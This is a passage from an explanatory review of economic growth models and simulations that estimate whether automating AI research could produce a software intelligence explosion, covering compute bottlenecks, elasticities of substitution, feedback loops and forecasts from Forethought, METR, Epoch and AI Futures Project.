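Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the essay on automating AI research, discusses this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In its simple form, the objection is that nobody can tell which ideas work without running experiments. AI could make better use of the available compute, but progress would then slow because each new idea would take more experiments to find.

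Epoch AI had made the argument more precise with an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment is about 0.7. Epoch concluded that an elasticity this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculates that with that elasticity, progress could never exceed about six times its present speed, but he isn't sure how Epoch got its tenfold limit. Epoch may have used the calculation above. With Davidson's ceiling of 5.7 and an r of 1.2, growth falls back to its starting rate after an eightfold improvement.

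Economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these estimates to AI, including that the elasticity is hard to measure and that the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two. An explosion would multiply AI labour by many orders of magnitude. These reasons make the estimates less informative, but they don't show that the true elasticity is higher.

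A better reason is that elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise research in days or weeks. He suggests that, in the extreme, they could replace an experiment by working through a neural network's calculations mentally. He accepts that this would be impractical. It also would not save compute, since AI systems think on chips too.

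The industrial estimates also describe adding more workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the typical one. Their median answer was six times. With equal weights, a sixfold gain is impossible unless the elasticity is above about 0.72. Davidson finds it implausible that the maximum speed is less than ten times today's, and doubts that it is below thirty times. He reasons that abundant AI labour could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. These guesses come from people who know the work, but nobody has observed research with unlimited labour, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could insist on a low maximum.

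The strongest reply to the objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a company can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. Both inputs in the formula then grow, and the ceiling rises with them. The sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative. Davidson points out that the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute over the past ten years, so the world has had enough compute for fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. But total compute grew over the same period, so researchers could run many more small and medium-sized experiments. We can't tell from this history what would happen if that growth stopped.

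Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier, although developers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. Davidson adds that some improvements, such as those to the software built around a finished model, need few large experiments. He argues that only one such route has to work, though it would also have to keep producing gains after the easy ones were gone.

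Forethought's note puts the elasticity most likely between 5/6 and 1, and concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages. Davidson says that values in this range make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table above shows a difference sooner. With a thousand times the labour, research effort rises tenfold at an elasticity of 5/6 and 32-fold at an elasticity of 1.

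Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. But if fixed compute caps research input at 32 times its starting level, and returns to research (r) are 1.2, growth falls back to its starting rate after only a 64-fold improvement in software. A 100,000-fold gain within a year therefore needs an elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour very close to 1, much higher returns to research, or experiments that need less and less compute without becoming less informative.

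### Feedback loops as products of elasticities

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI development as a diagram of arrows, without choosing one formula for research. Each arrow's strength is measured as an elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1 per cent. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and most of his co-authors are academic economists.

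Their core loop is the software loop, with one arrow from algorithms to capability and another from capability to research. The strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities. Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β in the Jones equation. Progress accelerates without any growth in people or chips if:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

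Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5 per cent. The core loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding a direct effect of 0.4 gives a total of 0.8, which is below 1, so growth slows. If AI became more useful in research and the 0.5 rose to 0.9, the total would be 1.12 and growth would accelerate. Growth can accelerate without full automation, and full automation does not guarantee that it will.

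#### How bottlenecks weaken a loop

The elasticities need not stay constant. In the formula with an elasticity of substitution of 2/3, 1 per cent more labour initially produces 0.5 per cent more research effort. After labour has grown a hundredfold with compute fixed, another 1 per cent produces only 0.09 per cent more. Every feedback loop that includes the link from labour to research effort is then less than a fifth as strong as it was. Cunningham and colleagues expect the same weakening if AI lacks some human skill, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing, or if compute for running AI researchers grows too slowly.

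A shortage of training compute would weaken the arrow from algorithms to capability instead. Much past progress in algorithms brought large gains only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

capability = training compute × the smaller of (algorithmic efficiency, training compute)

In this formula, once algorithmic efficiency exceeds training compute, better algorithms add nothing until the company buys more chips. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have reason to look for methods that work well at a constant scale, though past data can't show how well they would do.

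#### Growth spurts

AI may also improve only part of the training process. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55 per cent, a 1.8-fold gain in overall efficiency. Even if the step came to need almost no compute, the overall gain would only approach twofold. Progress could therefore accelerate for a time and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Progress would resume if AI learned to improve the other step.

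A spurt can also end because a component is close to its best possible performance. If the code that runs calculations on a chip uses 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and to help less in designing new kinds of model.

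In a METR experiment that fits this description, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. They found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. The curve for the agents comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about research in general.

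AI could also become very good at improving algorithms and at other easily checked work without becoming equally useful elsewhere. The software loop could then accelerate while the wider economy changed much more slowly.

#### Adding the money loop

When Cunningham and colleagues add the money loop to the model, economic output pays for compute and data, so neither stays fixed. The strengths of the software and money loops add up, so together they can produce acceleration even if each is too weak alone. For example, strengths of 0.6 for software and 0.5 for money would total 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

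This result assumes that a 1 per cent rise in output leads to 1 per cent more new compute, with no delay for building factories or power plants. If suppliers could not expand, some of the extra money would only raise the price of chips, and the loop would weaken. In the model, output can also mean one company's revenue instead of a country's output. One company can outbid others for scarce chips, but the whole industry cannot grow that way.

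### How close AI is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the software loop is already strong enough. They rearrange their condition into three factors:

returns to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs appear to have tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Scores rise by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 15 points when it grows tenfold. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Each extra point must then raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

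The estimate of AI's effect so far starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

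The comparison suggests that AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own, but the inputs are too uncertain to settle the matter. Changing one of them at a time gives these results:

| Change | Gain needed per point | Gain observed per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Staff productivity doubled instead of quadrupling | 15% | 4% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5 times a year | 18% | 9% |
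| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10 times a year | 7% | 9% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |

The first two changes widen the gap, and the last two reverse the conclusion. All the growth rates come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and the doubling is the upper end of what technical workers reported in a METR survey. The last row is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and an average over 16 points hides any recent increase.

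Other errors point in both directions. The fourfold figure is a self-assessment that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. It comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. It also describes staff productivity, but research depends on compute too. Research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort grew faster as a result, the returns to research would be lower than 1 and the threshold higher.

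Nobody outside the laboratories knows how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish this split, because in their model it determines how much each input contributes. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

### Automating more tasks and making AI cheaper to run

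In the Jones equation, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which still need people. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

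The tasks complement one another, so the human ones limit the total. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and compute for running it is unlimited, then:

maximum research effort = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, for which Tadepalli uses 0.61. When AI can do half the tasks, the maximum is about six times what the researchers could achieve alone, partly because they can all concentrate on the other half. When AI can do 90 per cent, the maximum is about 370 times. It therefore rises as AI can do more of the tasks, whereas in Davidson's version it is fixed.

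An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on the tasks it has already mastered, while progress waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover a growing number of tasks, and the total supply of research labour does not increase. The slower of the two determines the pace in the long run. Tadepalli expresses each as a return that must exceed 1:

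efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

The efficiency return is the same kind of ratio as r, here the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of laboratory staff. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and uses a rate of 0.86 for staff, or about 2.4-fold growth each year. The return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

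The capability return is harder to estimate because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has rated 378 categories of its own research work, but has published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. He also estimates how working hours divide between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

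This 60 per cent figure depends on just 15 tasks, those in the sample that took people longer than four hours. Including tasks of more than one hour lowers it to about 30 per cent, which would reduce the capability return to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research.

To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli draws 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from plausible ranges.

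| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only the capability return exceeds 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return exceeds 1 | 7% |
| Neither exceeds 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He places more trust in the finding that efficiency is the slower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

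The four estimates behind that growth rate differ widely. Three lie between 0.92 and 1.17, but the fourth, which counts only gains that do not depend on the scale of training, is 0.09. Using only the fourth estimate would give an efficiency return of about 0.1 and rule out an explosion. Half the weight goes to a study of falling prices for running openly available models. That study comes closest to measuring what the theory requires, but it covers few models and a short period.

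These results are compatible with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that AI is still below the threshold. That finding concerns whether the loop is strong enough at today's level of automation, whereas Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually accelerate if recent trends in automation and efficiency continued. He assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so his model doesn't describe full automation. He also treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task as merely more efficient at it.

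The most important omission in Tadepalli's model is compute for anything other than running AI researchers. Experiments and training runs use none, so a shortage of compute for them cannot slow research in the model. Tadepalli acknowledges this and describes the model as a theory of AI labour. If past research inputs included experiment compute, research effort would have grown at a rate of about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to 0.8, below the level needed for an explosion. If the supply of experiment compute also stopped growing, AI labour would have to make up for the missing experiments, and the return would fall further unless experiments came to need less compute.

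## Simulations in which ceilings and compute growth are modelled

Most growth models of AI research hold the number of chips fixed, but laboratories keep adding chips, and software cannot improve forever. Numerical simulations can include both the growth in chips and the limit on software. They update several quantities together in small time steps, so that this month's chips and algorithms affect next month's research, and they show how long each stage takes.

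### The Full Takeoff Model and its successors

This approach goes back to Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023). Davidson started from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI with human abilities. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, he then forecast how long AI would take to go from doing 20 per cent of human cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to doing nearly all of it.

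The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how the loop works. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in software and hardware research. This share and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers determine the total research effort. The model uses the Jones equation to calculate how much that effort improves software, and better software raises effective compute further.

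The increase in effective compute needed to go from 20 per cent to full automation is called the FLOP gap (a FLOP is an arithmetic operation). If the gap is four orders of magnitude and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years, or less if partly automated research speeds up progress.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and AI Futures Project reports that newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

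Several models have since reused parts of Davidson's. Epoch AI's GATE keeps the estimated compute requirement and models investment in more detail. The AI Futures Project's model uses results from tests of AI systems instead of the comparison with the brain. Davidson's later work examines what happens after full automation and how progress in one industry affects others.

### GATE and the cost of growing quickly

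*GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy. An imaginary planner decides how much output people consume and how much goes into chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. As AI takes over more tasks, output rises and the planner has more to invest, so GATE is mainly a model of the money loop. Its research equations depend on spending and have no separate term for AI researchers. It divides compute only between training and inference, so a shortage of compute for experiments cannot occur in the model.

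When computing is far from its physical limits, effective compute in GATE grows as follows:

growth rate of effective compute = growth rate of software efficiency − depreciation rate + (new computing capacity ÷ existing capacity)

Epoch estimates that chips wear out or become obsolete at a rate of about 30 per cent a year. It also cites studies in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, so software efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.52 to 0.92 a year. If deliveries of new chips stopped and software kept improving at those rates, effective compute would still grow by about 25 to 87 per cent a year.

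A planner in GATE who wants more chips quickly has to pay more for each one. If x is new capacity divided by existing capacity, the extra cost is:

actual cost ÷ normal cost = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)

The constants a and χ set the strength of the effect, and Epoch considers values of χ above 2. If a is 1 and χ is 3, for example, increasing capacity by half in a year costs 1.6 times the normal price, doubling it costs 2.3 times, and tripling it costs 4.3 times.

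Epoch justifies this formula partly by the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a chip factory and start production. But the formula represents this delay as a higher price, so a planner who pays enough gets the chips immediately, which no real company can do. In the standard version, the planner also knows the future, so GATE cannot produce the shortages and gluts that come from ordering too late or too much. An optional version makes investors uncertain about what AI will be able to do, which Epoch expects to slow investment.

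GATE also has ceilings for software and hardware. It multiplies the growth rate of each by the share of the distance to its ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. If software starts 13 orders of magnitude below its ceiling, then after it has improved by three, it grows 23 per cent more slowly than it would without the ceiling. A further ceiling represents the heat that computers give off. Epoch sets it at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, based on the best possible efficiency of present chip technology and 1 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Nvidia's H100 processor performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, so it would take roughly seven million billion of them to reach this limit. The cost of fast expansion affects growth long before computing reaches that scale.

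A developer who is short of training compute can also get better results by using more compute to run the finished model. In one of Epoch's examples, using 100 times as much inference compute has the same effect as using ten times as much training compute. This substitution works over only a few orders of magnitude, so it can postpone the effect of a shortage but not remove it.

With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, according to AI Futures Project. GATE leaves out the supply and quality of data, so a data shortage could delay automation beyond what it shows.

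### The AI Futures Model and research taste

AI Futures Project's simulation takes the growth of compute and staff at the leading AI company as an input. This assumed growth can slow in later years because of limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. The simulation therefore shows how such a slowdown would affect AI progress, but cannot predict when it will happen.

The model has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's programming. To estimate when this will happen, AI Futures Project extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. In the third, AI does all the research and improves until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Research effort at every stage is:

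research effort = research taste × number of experiments

Automated programming raises the number of experiments a company can run, but this gain fades as compute for experiments runs short. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can keep raising research effort after the number of experiments stops growing.

AI Futures Project tests whether better research taste could accelerate progress without more compute or better programming. In the central case, progress slows. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, so ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first. But progress speeds up in 38 per cent of simulations. In 17 per cent, each doubling takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last, so ten doublings take no more than about 3.2 times as long as the first. The result depends on how quickly taste improves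 and how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI Futures Project estimated how quickly taste improves partly from how quickly AI has overtaken people on other measures, which may be a poor guide to research taste.

Compute keeps growing in the full simulation, which makes both very fast and very slow outcomes less likely than in the group's earlier model, which held compute fixed after AI had automated programming. If the software loop weakens, new chips can still lead to superintelligence, but it will take longer.

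The earlier model also predicted that AI would automate programming about five years sooner than the newer one does. AI Futures Project attributes about one year of the difference to including experiment compute and another to assuming slower growth of compute and staff. About two years come from expecting less benefit from partly automated research, and the last year from other revised estimates. Scarce inputs therefore delay this automation by about two years but do not prevent it.

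The simulation leaves out data shortages and AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, uses his judgement to adjust for such omissions. His version of the model gives a 43 per cent chance that AI would go from automating programming to superintelligence in under three years, and he raises this to 60 per cent. He says an important reason is that the missing hardware and economic loops could have a large effect, even though they take longer than software research.

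METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for its many assumptions. The model has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's alternative. One of the 33 determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the forecast date for automated programming from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026 AI Futures Project extended its model to use AI companies' revenue and AI's measured effect on productivity, as well as the time horizon. The forecast dates moved slightly earlier, and the group said the broader evidence made it more confident in them.

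*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the opposite assumption about labour. In its main model, algorithms improve only through experiment compute, which replaces research effort in the Jones equation. If experiment compute grows steadily, the long-run result is:

growth rate of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experiment compute

If growth in compute falls by half, growth in algorithms eventually falls by half too, so the slowdown affects effective compute twice. A software explosion is impossible in the model because AI labour does not appear in the equation. The paper defends leaving it out as plausible if compute is the main bottleneck, and an appendix adds human researchers. The model is useful for working out what a compute slowdown would do under that assumption, but it can't show whether AI systems doing research could make up for one.

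### Software, hardware and the economy together

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and colleagues model the missing links between industries by treating research as a network. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

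A simplified case with only software and hardware shows why the links matter. Suppose software that is 1 per cent better raises the output of software research by 0.7 per cent, and the corresponding figure for hardware is 0.6 per cent. Both are below 1, so progress in either would slow down if it depended on itself alone. With links between them, it accelerates if:

effect of hardware on software × effect of software on hardware > (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.6)

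The right-hand side is 0.12, so effects of 0.3 and 0.5 would be enough, since their product is 0.15. Two loops that would each fade on their own can therefore keep each other going.

Davidson and colleagues also run a simulation based on recent trends in AI, in which growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Real growth cannot become infinite, so limits outside the simulation would have to slow it at roughly that point. They find that bottlenecks do not change the outcome if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's result that the maximum research effort rises with the share of tasks AI can do.

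Chan and colleagues note that manufacturing and construction usually delay hardware improvements by years. The delay might not stop growth from accelerating, but it could postpone the acceleration considerably.

### A software explosion that slows near its ceiling

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models the period after AI has taken over all AI research. It assumes that compute stays constant and that no human checks or decisions delay the work. At the start, 30 AI systems replace each researcher, each with the same ability but 30 times the speed, so research labour is 900 times what it was.

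Software has recently doubled in usefulness every three months, by their estimate. They divide this time by an initial speed-up, then calculate each later doubling from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r stands for the returns to research, and p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles. Progress accelerates while r is above 1. Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, until it reaches zero at the ceiling.

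Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times with random values from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They find a 57 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and an 18 per cent chance that at least ten years would. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are 41 and 12 per cent. They advise readers to trust at most one significant figure. "Three years" here means three years of recent progress from software and compute combined. They attribute half of that progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years of its usual progress to match it.

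#### How much comes from the initial speed-up

The one-year results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. Fitting three years of progress into one requires an average speed-up of six, and 60 per cent of the values drawn for the initial speed-up exceed that. Fitting in ten years requires an average of 20, which about 17 per cent exceed. These shares almost match the results of the full simulation, although progress accelerates in some runs and slows in others. The feedback loop matters more over four months. Three years of progress in that time would require an average speed-up of 18, which only 21 per cent of the initial values exceed, and ten years would require 60, which none reach.

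Nobody has measured the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers surveyed gave estimates equivalent to a tenfold speed-up of software when asked directly, and 28-fold when asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic formula gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of eightfold, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

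The estimate of returns to research also depends on judgement. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision and raise it to 4 to include gains in ability and improvements made after the main training run. They reduce this to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow, then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms suited to ever larger hardware. They finally reduce it to 1.2 to allow for progress before 2030. If they had reduced 4 to 2.5 instead of 3 in the experiment compute step, the final figure would have been just below 1.

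They also set the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, so fixed compute never caps research effort. With the equal weights used earlier and an elasticity of 5/6, the cap would be 32 times the starting level. A 900-fold increase in labour would raise research effort tenfold, leaving room for only about another threefold increase.

#### How far away the ceiling is

Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling from the same comparison with human learning as the physical limits described earlier. They assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations, about four orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning, with a range of two to six. They then estimate how far learning could improve beyond the human brain:

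| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological limits on the learning algorithm | 3 to 100 times |
| The best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better basic learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
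| Direct communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

These gains multiply to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and people gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They count each one as a year of progress, since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

The ceiling affects progress long before software reaches it. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls steadily to zero, so progress stops accelerating after software has covered 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance, where r₀ is the starting value of r. If r starts at 1.2, acceleration stops a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and the pace peaks at about 1.3 times its initial level. If r starts at 2.4, acceleration continues for 58 per cent of the way.

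With the initial speed-up and p at their middle values, the formulas give these amounts of progress in the first year:

| Starting value of r | Ceiling 6 years away | 11 years away | 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 2.4 | 5.8 years | 10 years | 15 years |

When r is high, software nearly reaches the ceiling within the year, so the result depends almost entirely on how far away the ceiling is assumed to be. The ceiling hardly matters when r is low, because progress fades.

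The model becomes hard to believe in the bottom row, where a ceiling 11 years away and an r of 2.4 make software double about every five hours at its fastest. That leaves no time to train new models. In another version, Davidson and Houlden use some of the software gains to shorten training, so that its duration halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. The chances of fitting several years of progress into one barely change, at 57 per cent for three years and 19 per cent for ten. But this version assumes that developers can keep shortening training however fast progress becomes.

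A third version starts before AI has taken over all research and lets AI's contribution grow over five years. Software then starts further from the ceiling, at a median distance of 14 years, and the median value of r is 1.7. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to 32 per cent, while the chance of fitting three years into one rises only to 59 per cent. The ceiling and the returns to research therefore matter most for the extreme outcomes.

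The estimated distance to the ceiling could be too large or too small. Epoch found a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, but no example of a much larger gain. Even the nearest ceiling in the simulation would require a millionfold gain. On the other hand, readers in an online discussion of the Forethought paper objected that its range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude was too narrow. The reply was that a wider range would be fair and would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

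The assumption that r falls steadily may be just as important. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns could drop while software was still far from the ceiling if many of the remaining improvements required huge experiments. Returns could also stay high until software was within a factor of ten of the ceiling. A distant physical limit therefore doesn't guarantee fast progress with today's chips.

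#### Adding the ceilings for hardware

At tenfold growth a year, the physical limits estimated by Davidson and colleagues would allow about 13 years of progress from software alone. Adding better chip technology would extend this to about 19 years, and also expanding chip production as far as energy captured on Earth allows would extend it to about 24.

The hardware gains matter most if software progress stalls early, because a company with a fixed set of chips would then have little room to improve, while one that kept receiving better chips could keep improving.

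### Which assumptions decide the outcome

In the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, the forecast date depends most on how much compute full automation requires. Once AI does all the research, the most important factors are the returns to further research, the initial speed-up and the distance to the ceiling. GATE, the AI Futures Model and Davidson and Houlden's simulation all leave out the delay between ordering a chip factory and using it. They can show the effects of scarce or expensive compute, but not how a sudden rise in demand leads to a temporary stall.

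| Model | Compute | What slows progress | Result | Most important assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Grows through spending and better chips | Harder ideas and tasks that still need people | AGI in 2040; about a decade earlier with newer data | Compute needed for full automation; FLOP gap |
| *GATE* | Grows through investment, at a rising cost | Cost of fast expansion; software and hardware ceilings | AGI in 2034 | Compute needed for full automation; cost of fast expansion |
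| AI Futures Project | Follows an assumed path that can slow | Scarce experiments and harder ideas | Better taste alone accelerates progress in 38% of runs | Growth of the time horizon; improvement in research taste |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Follows an assumed path | Slower growth in experiment compute | Algorithms slow down along with compute | AI labour cannot replace experiments |
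| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | Can grow through hardware research and a richer economy | Harder ideas and unautomated tasks | Infinite growth within six years | Strength of links between sectors; speed of automation |
| Davidson and Houlden | Fixed | Harder ideas and the software ceiling | At least three years of progress in one: 57%; at least ten: 18% | Initial speed-up; returns to research; distance to the ceiling |

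## Statistical studies and experiments on how far research depends on compute

AI may soon supply much more research labour than any company could hire. Whether that labour would speed up research without more chips depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Most of the growth models and simulations assume an answer, but a few studies have tried to measure how well it can, using company data, small models trained with old and new methods, and AI agents working on a real optimisation problem.

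Tom Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025) describes research as a search across unknown terrain. He argues that AI doesn't help if every point in the terrain is an independent random draw, because progress then depends only on how many points researchers can test. If the terrain has some hidden structure, AI could help a great deal, since a few tests would reveal where to look next.

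### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips can easily replace people, companies should have responded by buying a lot more compute per employee. The elasticity, σ, is the strength of that response:

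ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu's estimate is 2.58. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. Compute and labour would then be strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of chips would not cap research effort.

They then changed one assumption. As a company's largest models grow, its experiments may have to grow too if they are to reveal anything about those models. So Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of experiments near the frontier that a company can afford:

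number of experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x is how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still learn from it, so if a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. With this change the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

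Both estimates come from the same history, in which companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute and a shrinking share on wages. The price of a unit of compute was falling, so the growing share means that companies were substituting compute for labor. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Using that price instead, the growing share suggests that companies found experiments hard to replace with labor.

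Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. The table gives each estimate with its standard error in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
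| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

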